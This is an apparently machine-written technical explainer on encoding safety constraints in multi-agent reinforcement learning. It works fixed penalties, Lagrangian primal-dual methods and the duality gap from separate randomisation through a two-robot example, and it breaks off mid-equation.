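# Encoding safety constraints in the value functions of multi-agent reinforcement learning

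## Agents, costs and the places where a safety rule can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots, cars at a junction or controllers of neighbouring traffic lights, learn in the same environment at the same time. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward leaves out, for example that the robots must not collide or drop what they carry. An agent that maximises reward gives these requirements no weight until a designer writes them into the quantity it maximises, the limits on that maximisation, or the agent's behaviour directly.

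### One agent, then several

At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step forever gives a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

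The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π throughout. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Many learning algorithms alternate between estimating these functions and shifting the policy towards actions with a high Q. In actor-critic methods, one neural network, the critic, estimates the values and another, the actor, represents the policy.

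A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to n agents. Each agent i picks an action a_i, and these form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n), which affects both the reward and the next state. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, and V and Q are defined as they are for a single agent, but with the joint policy and joint action. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 joint actions, or nearly ten million.

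One game, small enough to work through by hand, serves as the example for every method. Two robots must carry a load together to a loading bay. Each chooses between a fast ramp, F, and a slow corridor, S.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Reward (shared) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 4 | 1 |
| F | S | 0 | 0 |
| S | F | 0 | 0 |
| S | S | 2 | 0 |

The cost of 1 represents the danger to the load when both robots take it up the ramp at speed. If they split up, the load stays on the floor, so they earn no reward and cause no damage. The game has one state and lasts one step, so discounting has no effect and the return is the reward in the table.

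### Costs and budgets

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with one or more cost functions and an upper limit, the budget, for each. The cost value V_c(s) is built like V, with costs in place of rewards: it is the expected discounted sum of costs from state s under the given policies. The agents then face this problem, where s₀ is the starting state and d the budget:

maximise V(s₀) over joint policies, subject to V_c(s₀) ≤ d

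If there are several costs, each has its own such inequality, and a joint policy is feasible if it satisfies all of them. Reward and cost are measured separately, so the designer has to specify how much harm is tolerable but not how much reward would offset a unit of harm.

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) uses a 4 × 4 grid world as a test. Two agents look for short paths to a target and incur a penalty of 1 whenever they enter the same cell. The penalty budgets were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows an average of one shared cell per ten runs.

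The formulation comes from the theory of controlled queues and networks. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Theorists extended the idea to games with several players from about 2000. It is now the usual model in the learning literature. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use it.

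When agents compete, generally no joint policy is best for everyone, so the solution is defined as an equilibrium instead of a maximum. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two opponents who share one budget. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, a player who changes policy alone either breaks the constraint or gains nothing. The two robots have a common reward, so their problem doesn't need an equilibrium concept.

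The cost value is an average, so a budget on it does not directly limit the cost of any single run. A team that incurs a cost of 0.5 in every run meets a budget of 0.5, and so does a team that incurs 50 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Chance constraints, conditional value at risk and state-wise constraints address the bad runs more directly. Discounting causes a less obvious problem. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of a collision at the start, although the damage is the same. For this reason, *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses an undiscounted cost that counts the worst violation of an episode in full, whenever it happens.

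### Why one agent's safety depends on the others

Agents that are each safe locally can be unsafe together. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two cars that reach a junction without traffic lights and each decide to cross, unaware of the other. In the notation above, V_c is a function of the joint policy, so a driver who changes nothing can go from within the cost budget to far over it because another driver starts driving differently.

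Formulations differ in how an agent's cost depends on the other agents. Gu and colleagues let each agent's cost depend on the state and that agent's own action, so the others affect it only through the states they bring about. They argue that this is realistic because a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody else at that instant, but the traffic it disrupts causes hazards soon after. *Safety-Gymnasium* uses the same form. Diddigi and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues instead make the cost depend on the joint action. So does *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024), which gives all agents the same cost function and leaves differing costs to future work.

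In the two-robot table, the cost must depend on the joint action. F costs 1 when the other robot also chooses F and 0 when it chooses S, so no function of robot 1's action alone gives the right cost. A cost on each robot's own action could work if we added a state "both on the ramp", but this would enlarge the game and delay the cost by one step.

A shared cost doesn't identify which agent should change its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe three warehouse robots pushing a payload towards an obstacle, where one should push sideways while the other two keep going. If training assigns the cost equally to all three, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead divides each rise in cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation. In simulated payload transport, teams trained this way finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as constrained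 baselines. The method requires differentiable dynamics to trace the violation back to individual actions.

The dependence also complicates learning. Diddigi and colleagues describe three arrangements. A single controller can choose the joint action for all the agents, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Independent learners avoid this problem, but each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn, so what it has learned about them may be out of date. The compromise is a central critic with a separate actor for each agent.

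This compromise is an instance of centralised training with decentralised execution, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls the most common approach in the field. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm may use any available information. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the other agents' policies and a joint value estimate as examples. In deployment, each agent acts on its own observations. The scheme works because only the actors run at execution time, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out. A cost critic can therefore learn during training that "both cross" is dangerous and shape the two policies accordingly, but neither car has that critic at the real junction.

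Decentralised execution also restricts the joint policy itself. If the agents share no random signal, their joint policy is a product policy:

π(a|s) = π_1(a_1|s) · π_2(a_2|s) · … · π_n(a_n|s)

Each agent randomises independently of the others. Two agents can agree in advance on one joint action, but they cannot switch at random between two joint actions and stay coordinated. Similarly, two people who each toss a fair coin get matching results only half the time, and even with biased coins they can't always match unless every toss lands on the same side.

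### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Several methods compare one policy with another, nearly always by KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

Take two actions, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

D(p‖q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

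D(q‖p) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. If p becomes (1, 0), then D(p‖q) is ln 2, about 0.693, while D(q‖p) is infinite, because q gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under p. For product policies, the divergence in a given state is the sum of the agents' individual divergences, so each agent can compute its own share.

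KL divergence also explains the form of entropy-regularised policies. The entropy of a policy in a state, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s), measures how random its choices are. Entropy-regularised learning adds α · H(π) to the reward at every step, where the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. The usual motive is better exploration. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the optimal policy for continuous actions. With a finite set of actions, a sum replaces their integral:

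π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α), summed over all actions b

The Q in this formula includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. To see why the formula holds, write p* for the distribution on its right-hand side. In any one state, with Q held fixed, a little algebra turns the objective into

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) + α · H(π) = α · ln Z(s) − α · D(π‖p*)

The policy appears only in the last term. That term is never positive, and it vanishes exactly when π equals p*.

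Suppose two actions have Q-values 2 and 1. The better action has probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.88 at α = 0.5. As α goes to 0, the policy approaches the ordinary one that always takes the best action. Neural networks cannot represent every such distribution, so *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, uses an update that picks the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the exponential form among those the network can represent.

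Because of the exponential form, every action with a finite Q keeps some probability at any positive temperature. If an unsafe action's Q is 5 below that of the only alternative, the agent still chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁵) at α = 1, or about once in 150 decisions.

### Where the rule can enter

A designer can put the safety rule into the reward. The agents then maximise the value of r − βc for some fixed weight β, and any standard algorithm will work because only the reward numbers it receives have changed. However, somebody has to choose β, and that choice determines how much reward offsets a given amount of harm.

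Imposing the safety rule as a constraint on the optimisation gives the constrained Markov game defined above. This keeps the reward r and the cost c separate, and the designer sets a limit on cost instead of a penalty weight. The algorithm becomes more complicated because it must estimate cost values as well as reward values, and must either search only among joint policies that satisfy the limit or at least end at one that does.

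The designer can also add a term that compares policies. Subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from a trusted policy keeps the agents close to behaviour the designer considers safe. Adding a multiple of the divergence from an adversary policy, one trained to do harm, pushes them away from it. Entropy regularisation has the same structure. With n actions, D(π‖uniform) = ln n − H(π), so an entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a penalty for divergence from the uniform policy. For example, the policy (0.9, 0.1) above has entropy 0.325, so its divergence from uniform is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The safety such a term provides depends on how good its reference policy is.

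*DESTA* (2021), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, classifies the methods differently. It groups penalties and constraints together as changes to the objective, and separates them from methods that use prior knowledge about safe states to restrict the policy while it learns. A shield, which replaces an unsafe action before the agent executes it, also restricts behaviour directly and can leave the value function unchanged.

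In the two-robot example, a penalty in the reward lowers the 4 in the top row of the table. A constraint leaves the 4 unchanged and limits how often both robots may take the ramp together. A policy term acts on each robot's probability of choosing F, regardless of what the other robot does.

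## Fixed penalties in the reward

With a fixed penalty, the agents learn from the reward r_λ = r − λc, where λ is the constant weight written β above. Values are expected sums of rewards, so the penalty carries over to them directly. For any given joint policy,

V_λ(s) = V(s) − λ · V_c(s)

Q_λ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the action-value function built from costs. The agents need not share a reward. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study buildings that each manage their own energy use but together must keep the voltage of the power network within limits. Each building receives its own reward minus a weighted common cost. They recommend that the critic learn V and V_c separately and combine them afterwards, because the estimate for a given policy then stays correct when λ changes.

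### When a finite weight is enough

Suppose the requirement is zero cost, costs are never negative and at least one joint policy meets the requirement. Let π₀ be the best of the zero-cost policies. A policy π with a positive cost value does worse than π₀ on the penalised objective exactly when

λ > (V(π) − V(π₀)) / V_c(π)

with all values taken at the starting state. The right-hand side is the return gained per unit of cost incurred. A game with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic joint policies, so this ratio has a largest value, and any λ above it makes every unsafe policy worse than π₀. Randomising doesn't help an unsafe policy, because its return and cost are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies.

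In the two-robot game, only the joint action (F, F) has a cost. Its ratio is (4 − 2)/1 = 2, so any λ above 2 makes the slow corridor optimal. At λ = 3, taking the ramp together is worth 1 and taking the corridor together is worth 2.

That threshold applies to the best joint policy, which robots that learn separately may not find. At λ = 3, a robot whose partner always takes the ramp gets 1 for F and 0 for S, so both robots stay on the ramp. F is the better choice for each robot whenever the other chooses F more than two-thirds of the time. λ must exceed 4 before a robot gets a higher reward by leaving the ramp while its partner stays. A designer who trains the robots independently may therefore need twice the weight that a central controller needs.

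With continuous actions, there may be no penalty weight large enough to prevent violations. Suppose a robot can exceed a speed limit by any amount x, for which it receives a reward of √x and a penalty of λx, where λ is the weight. The reward per unit of excess speed is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. The robot maximises √x − λx at x = 1/(4λ²), so it still speeds a little however large λ is.

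### Proved thresholds

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty also exists for a class of control problems with infinitely many states. In these problems, rewards are bounded, the dynamics are deterministic and the system must never enter a set of failure states. Failure is already unavoidable from some other states, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. The paper's main assumption is that, once outside the kernel, the system fails within a fixed number of steps, T_f, whatever the controller does.

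The controller receives a penalty p when it fails. Outside the kernel, failure is unavoidable, so raising p lowers the values there without limit. Inside the kernel, the values can't fall below a fixed level because a safe controller never incurs the penalty. Once p exceeds some finite threshold, leaving the kernel is never optimal, so every optimal controller is safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe controller. Raising p further doesn't make the optimum worse. However, the designer can rarely compute the smallest sufficient penalty, because that requires knowing the kernel.

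This theorem applies to a cooperative team run by one central controller, with the joint action as the control input. It does not apply to a single agent whose teammates randomise, because the dynamics are not deterministic from that agent's point of view.

Entropy regularisation also weakens the guarantee, because the exponential policy gives every action a nonzero probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that with an entropy bonus, a large enough penalty secures δ-safety, which allows a small tolerance δ instead of a strict ban. If one controller picks the robots' joint action at temperature α = 1, it chooses (F, F) with probability 3.8% at λ = 5 and about 0.03% at λ = 10.

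When the environment itself is random, even the safest policy may sometimes fail. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They look for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are, within a known range from R_min to R_max. Their answer uses two properties of the environment:

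- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the run.
- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences.

The penalty is then (R_max − R_min) · D/C, or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is larger. The formula is the earlier ratio with worst-case values, since an unsafe policy can gain at most R_max − R_min on each of D steps, and in some state it raises the probability of failure by at least C.

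Their example is a short chain of states. An unsafe state is one step away, the safe goal is two steps away, and each ordinary step earns −1. If entering the unsafe state also earns −1, the agent goes there, because its total reward is −1 instead of −2. A penalty above 2 makes it go to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2, C = 1 and a reward range of 1.

The 2023 paper presented the formula as the exact dividing line between safe and unsafe behaviour. A later version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) claims only that D and C give an upper and a lower bound on the smallest sufficient penalty. It adds that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The 2023 analysis also assumes no discounting and that entering an unsafe state ends the run. It treats all unsafe states as equally bad, which Nangue Tasse and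 colleagues acknowledge makes their agents very risk-averse.

Controllability is likely to be a problem in teams. If an agent can change the probability of a collision by only 0.01 by switching between two policies, because the rest depends on its teammates' driving, then C is at most 0.01. With a reward range of 1, the formula then gives a penalty of at least 100 times D.

### Harm that arrives late

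Discounting raises the threshold whenever the damage comes later than the gain. Suppose the two robots collect their reward of 4 immediately, but the load breaks 200 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the damage is weighted by 0.99^200, or about 0.134. The ramp then has a lower return than the corridor only if 4 − 0.134λ < 2, so λ must exceed about 14.9, roughly 7.5 times the undiscounted threshold of 2. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.4 billion times the undiscounted one.

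An agent that can keep earning on the way to failure needs a still larger penalty. Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a worst safe value of 0. The sufficient penalty that Massiani and colleagues derive is about 2 if failure follows immediately and about 655 if it can take 200 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar figure by another route. There the agent pays C at every step after a violation, forever, and it suffices that

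C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where H is the longest possible delay between an unsafe action and the violation, and C here stands for the penalty, not controllability. For the same numbers C must exceed about 6.5 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 646.

Raising λ to deter delayed damage also increases the penalty for immediate damage by the same factor. A designer could instead apply the penalty when the damage becomes unavoidable, but identifying that moment again requires finding the viability kernel.

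### Budgets above zero

A fixed penalty works much less well when the designer permits some risk. Suppose the two robots have a budget of 0.5 and, for now, share a random signal, so they can take the ramp together with probability p and the corridor together otherwise. Their return is 2 + 2p and their cost is p, so the best policy within the budget has p = 0.5, a return of 3 and a cost of 0.5.

The penalised objective is 2 + (2 − λ)p, a straight line in p:

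| Weight | What maximises the objective | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | always the ramp | 4 | 1 |
| λ = 2 | any p from 0 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| λ = 3 | always the corridor | 2 | 0 |

The robots exceed the risk budget when λ is below 2 and take no risk at all when it is above 2, even though the budget allows some. At exactly 2, the right policy is optimal but scores no higher than always taking the ramp. Without a shared signal, only the two pure choices tie at λ = 2, because robots that randomise separately sometimes make different choices.

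Massiani and colleagues give a single-agent example of the same problem. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave, collect a reward of 1 and then fail. The risk limit allows it to leave with probability 0.1. The agent always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. If the penalty is exactly 10, every probability of leaving has the same value. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

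One alternative is to penalise only the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. According to the review of penalty methods in *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as a square, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite weight, under further conditions. With a squared penalty of weight 10 on the excess, the robots choose p = 0.6, and in general they overshoot the budget by one divided by the weight. A penalty proportional to the excess gives p = 0.5 for any weight above 2. However, the excess depends on the expected cost of the whole policy, so it cannot be included in the reward for any single step, and a standard algorithm no longer suffices.

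### Large penalties in training

In the zero-cost case, a larger penalty does no harm to the optimum, but its size still matters in practice because the learner has to find that optimum from noisy samples. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) observe in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that small penalties produce multi-agent policies that violate the constraints, while large penalties worsen task performance.

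Large penalties for rare events make the return noisy. Suppose one run in a hundred ends in a collision and the penalty is 1,000. The penalty averages 10 per run, with a standard deviation of about 100. The average over 100 runs therefore has a standard error of about 10, which is enough to hide a difference of 1 in the task return. *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights can amplify the variance of the updates and make behaviour overly conservative. When a team shares the penalty, agents that had no part in the collision receive the same noisy signal.

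Heavy penalties also discourage exploration. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), heavy penalties for early violations can trap agents in local optima and keep them away from risky regions with high rewards. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison methods. Its penalised quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, starts from a policy that can already follow a path, which avoids poor early exploration.

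Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random move replaced the agent's own with probability 0.25. They compared lava penalties from 0 to 5 over 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each. Training took longer to converge with larger penalties, and small penalties produced policies that led the agent into the lava.

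Raising a penalty sometimes has almost no effect. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports an obstacle-avoidance task in which the collision penalty rose from 0.2 to 5, with ten training runs at the higher value. At 5, the clearance was 9.9 mm, and neither the clearance nor the rate of safe success differed detectably from the results at 0.2. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies only on contact, so a policy that passes very close to the obstacle incurs no penalty at either value. To get a wider margin, the designer has to change what the reward measures as well as its weight.

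A penalty weight tuned on one task may not suit another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard corrects unsafe actions and the agent receives a penalty based on the unsafe action it proposed. Only high weights gave stable learning on a quadrotor, but learning converged best with a low weight on a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal. The appropriate weight also depends on the units of the cost. When *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the cost of falling into a hole in a test environment, it needed a higher weight to achieve similar results.

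The agent can also set the penalty from its own estimates. Nangue Tasse and colleagues track the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far and use the difference as the penalty. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach goals among hazards, in a version of the task where any collision ended the run. Their agent failed far less often than an ordinary learner and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, though its returns were lower. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and emphasise that it adds no settings to tune. Both works study a single agent. In a team, an agent's value estimates shift as the other agents learn, so the penalty would shift too.

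### Rules that no reward can express

The failure with a budget of 0.5 occurs with any reward on the robots' joint actions, not only r − λc. The expected value is always a straight line in p, so if p = 0.5 is optimal, p = 1 is too. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the general limits of such rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider tasks specified by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Markov rewards capture many tasks of each kind, but not all. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

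*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. A safety rule of this form might require a robot that passes two charging points on each round to stop at exactly one, because stopping at both overloads the circuit and stopping at neither drains the battery. The robot's state records only which point it has reached.

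Let x₁ and x₀ be the rewards for stopping and passing at the first point, and y₁ and y₀ those at the second, with any discount included. The two acceptable policies must have the same value v, so x₁ + y₀ = v and x₀ + y₁ = v. Adding these gives x₁ + x₀ + y₁ + y₀ = 2v. The two unacceptable policies are worth x₁ + y₁ and x₀ + y₀, which also add up to 2v. At least one of them is therefore worth v or more, so maximizing the reward does not rule it out.

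Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records whether the robot stopped at the first point, the penalty at the second point can depend on whether it did. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, can express such a rule. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can also express it.

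If exactly one of two robots must use a charging point, a team reward that adds up one term for each robot's own action can't express the rule, but a reward that depends on the robots' joint action can. The designer therefore has to decide what the reward may depend on before choosing the penalty weight λ.

The positive results for penalties are consistent with this because they cover cases where a single state is enough to tell whether a violation has occurred. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider unsafe states that end the run, and Massiani and colleagues consider a failure set that the controller must never enter. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate examine three harder classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on risk, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A limit on average cost involves two objectives,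 reward and cost, while a limit on the worst outcomes depends on risk.

A designer can express more by keeping several signals separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward with several components characterises that set. Two costs are enough for the charging points. One counts stops, the other counts passes, and each has a budget of 1 per round. The only deterministic policies within both budgets are the two acceptable ones. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each point also stays within both budgets on average, but it breaks the rule in half of its rounds.

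## Constraints with learned multipliers

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how much reward a unit of harm is worth. In the primal-dual method, the designer instead sets a budget d, and the learning algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ, raising it while the agents' cost exceeds d and lowering it while the cost is below d. A weight adjusted this way is usually called a Lagrange multiplier, or multiplier for short.

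### The primal-dual loop

The method starts from the Lagrangian, a function of the joint policy and the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V(s₀) − λ · (V_c(s₀) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a policy that exceeds the budget, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. For a policy within the budget, the lowest value of L is V(s₀), reached at λ = 0. So the original constrained problem amounts to choosing the policy whose lowest L is highest. The primal-dual method takes the two steps in the opposite order. For each λ it looks for the highest L that any policy can reach, and then for the λ that makes this number smallest:

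g(λ) = max L(π, λ) over joint policies π

multiplier problem: minimise g(λ) over λ ≥ 0

Every policy within the budget has L ≥ V(s₀), so g(λ) is at least the best return among those policies. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest g(λ) and that best return. Strong duality means the gap is zero.

In its simplest form, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policies on the reward r − λc, with any algorithm for ordinary Markov games.
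2. Run the new policies and estimate their cost value V_c(s₀).
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η · (V_c(s₀) − d)), where η is a small step size.

Step 3 moves λ downhill on g, whose slope is d − V_c(s₀). Researchers call this step dual ascent because most theorists minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and the same step then goes uphill. Tabas and colleagues point out that λ stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, or when the cost is below the budget and λ is already 0.

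Suppose the two robots have a budget of 0.5, a central controller picks their joint action, and η = 0.6. At λ = 0 they take the ramp together, at a cost of 1, so λ rises by 0.6 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 per round until it reaches 2.1. The ramp is then worth 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 and the corridor 2, so the robots switch to the corridor, their cost drops to 0, and λ falls back to 1.8. From then on they alternate between the ramp, which exceeds the budget by 0.5, and the corridor, which uses none of it. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 2, but the policy still switches between the two.

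Practical versions update everything at once, at different speeds, rather than finishing step 1 before changing λ. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, describe such a scheme for teams whose members each see only part of the state. Networks that summarise the observations learn fastest, the policies more slowly and the multipliers slowest of all, so the policies have nearly settled for the current multipliers at each update. The theory requires the ratio of each step size to the next faster one to shrink to zero. Khan and Subramanian remark that practical implementations rarely satisfy the theory's conditions.

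### Separate critics for reward and cost

Each change in λ changes the reward the agents learn from, so a critic that estimates the combined value goes out of date. Suppose a critic trained at λ = 1 correctly estimates the value of taking the ramp together as 3. If λ rises to 2, the true value falls to 2, but the critic's estimate stays at 3 until it has trained on enough new data.

The separate reward and cost critics that Tabas and colleagues recommend avoid this problem. For the ramp, the reward critic's value is 4 and the cost critic's is 1, so the combined estimate at λ = 2 is immediately 4 − 2 · 1 = 2. The derivative of the combined value with respect to λ is −V_c, so the error introduced by changing λ depends only on the cost critic's accuracy. A designer could also give a single critic λ as an extra input, but Tabas and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee good estimates at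 values of λ not seen in training.

They also calculate how much separate critics can reduce the temporal-difference error, the usual training signal for a critic. This error is the mismatch between the critic's estimate for one state and the reward plus its discounted estimate for the next. With a single constraint, separate critics can reduce the mean square of this error by up to the variance of λ times the mean square of the cost. If λ fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one step in five has a cost of 1, the reduction is at most 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05. The reduction disappears once λ has settled, so it matters most early in training.

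In their simulation, two agents each try to reach a landmark, but the landmarks lie outside the safe region, so the agents cannot both arrive without breaking the constraint. Over five training runs, the agents with separate critics had safer policies throughout, both with the ordinary cost term and with a variant that Tabas and colleagues designed to limit the probability of violations. The cost critic also provides the estimate at the starting state that is needed in step 3 of the loop.

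A coordinator gives all the agents in this scheme the same multipliers during training, though their rewards differ. Some agents may therefore give up more reward than others to keep the system safe. Tabas and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

### Why a single agent has no gap

A policy's occupation measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Return and cost are both weighted sums of it:

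V(s₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

V_c(s₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a)

Any weighted average μ of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of a policy, the one that picks action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_b μ(s, b). The set of occupation measures is therefore convex. With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem becomes a linear programme, and a linear programme with a finite optimum has no duality gap.

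In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding result for a general class of policies, although the problem isn't convex in the policy. They also bound the loss from using policies with a limited number of parameters, since neural networks can't represent every policy exactly.

Such theorems usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the budget. The condition also limits the multiplier, by the argument that Khan and Subramanian use. The best λ is at most the gap between the highest possible return and the strictly safe policy's return, divided by the budget that this policy leaves unused. For the two robots, the corridor gives a bound of (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, and the best λ is 2. A designer can use such a bound to keep λ from growing without limit while the policies are still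 poor.

A zero duality gap doesn't make the final policy safe, though. The centrally controlled robots above have no gap and still alternate. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian has the same tie as a fixed penalty of 2, so it doesn't single out the even mixture of ramp and corridor. Khan and Subramanian likewise note that in their own method, a policy that is optimal for the Lagrangian may violate the constraints even with the best multiplier.

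### What separate randomisation costs

Now let the robots act without a shared signal. Robot 1 takes the ramp with probability x and robot 2 with probability y, so the cost is xy and the return is

4xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y) = 6xy + 2 − 2(x + y)

For a given cost xy, the return is highest when x + y is smallest, which happens when x = y. At the full budget, x = y = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and the return is 3 + 2 − 2.83 = 2.17. The robots split up in 41% of runs and leave the load on the floor. If they shared one coin toss, they would earn 3 at the same cost.

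| Joint behaviour | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always take the corridor | 2 | 0 |
| Each takes the ramp with probability 0.707, separately | 2.17 | 0.5 |
| A shared coin decides between ramp and corridor | 3 | 0.5 |

The robots gain nothing by randomising separately if the budget is below 4/9. At a budget of 0.4, for instance, their best option is to always take the corridor, for a return of 2, while a suitably biased shared coin gives a return of 2.8.

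The multiplier problem doesn't register this loss. For a fixed λ, some deterministic joint action maximises the Lagrangian, and two robots can carry out a deterministic joint action without any signal. So g(λ) is the same function with and without the coin:

g(λ) = max(4 − λ, 2) + 0.5λ

The dual function falls until λ = 2, where it equals 3, and then rises. The best return with separate randomisation is 2.17, so the duality gap is 3 − 2.17 = 0.83. The same argument applies to any cooperative game with finitely many states and actions in which every agent sees the state. The optimal value of the multiplier problem is the best return a team could achieve with shared randomness, and the duality gap is the return the team loses by randomising separately.

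The learners are unlikely to stop at the best product policy, either. At λ = 3.17, a robot whose partner takes the ramp with probability 0.707 gets 0.59 from either the ramp or the corridor, so it has no reason to change its own probability. But if one robot becomes slightly more likely to take the ramp, the ramp becomes the better choice for the other, and both drift towards it. A small change in the other direction sends both to the corridor. A central controller at λ = 3.17 would choose the corridor outright, which is worth 2.

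In terms of occupation measures, separate randomisation adds a requirement. The probabilities of the four joint actions must satisfy

μ(F, F) · μ(S, S) = μ(F, S) · μ(S, F)

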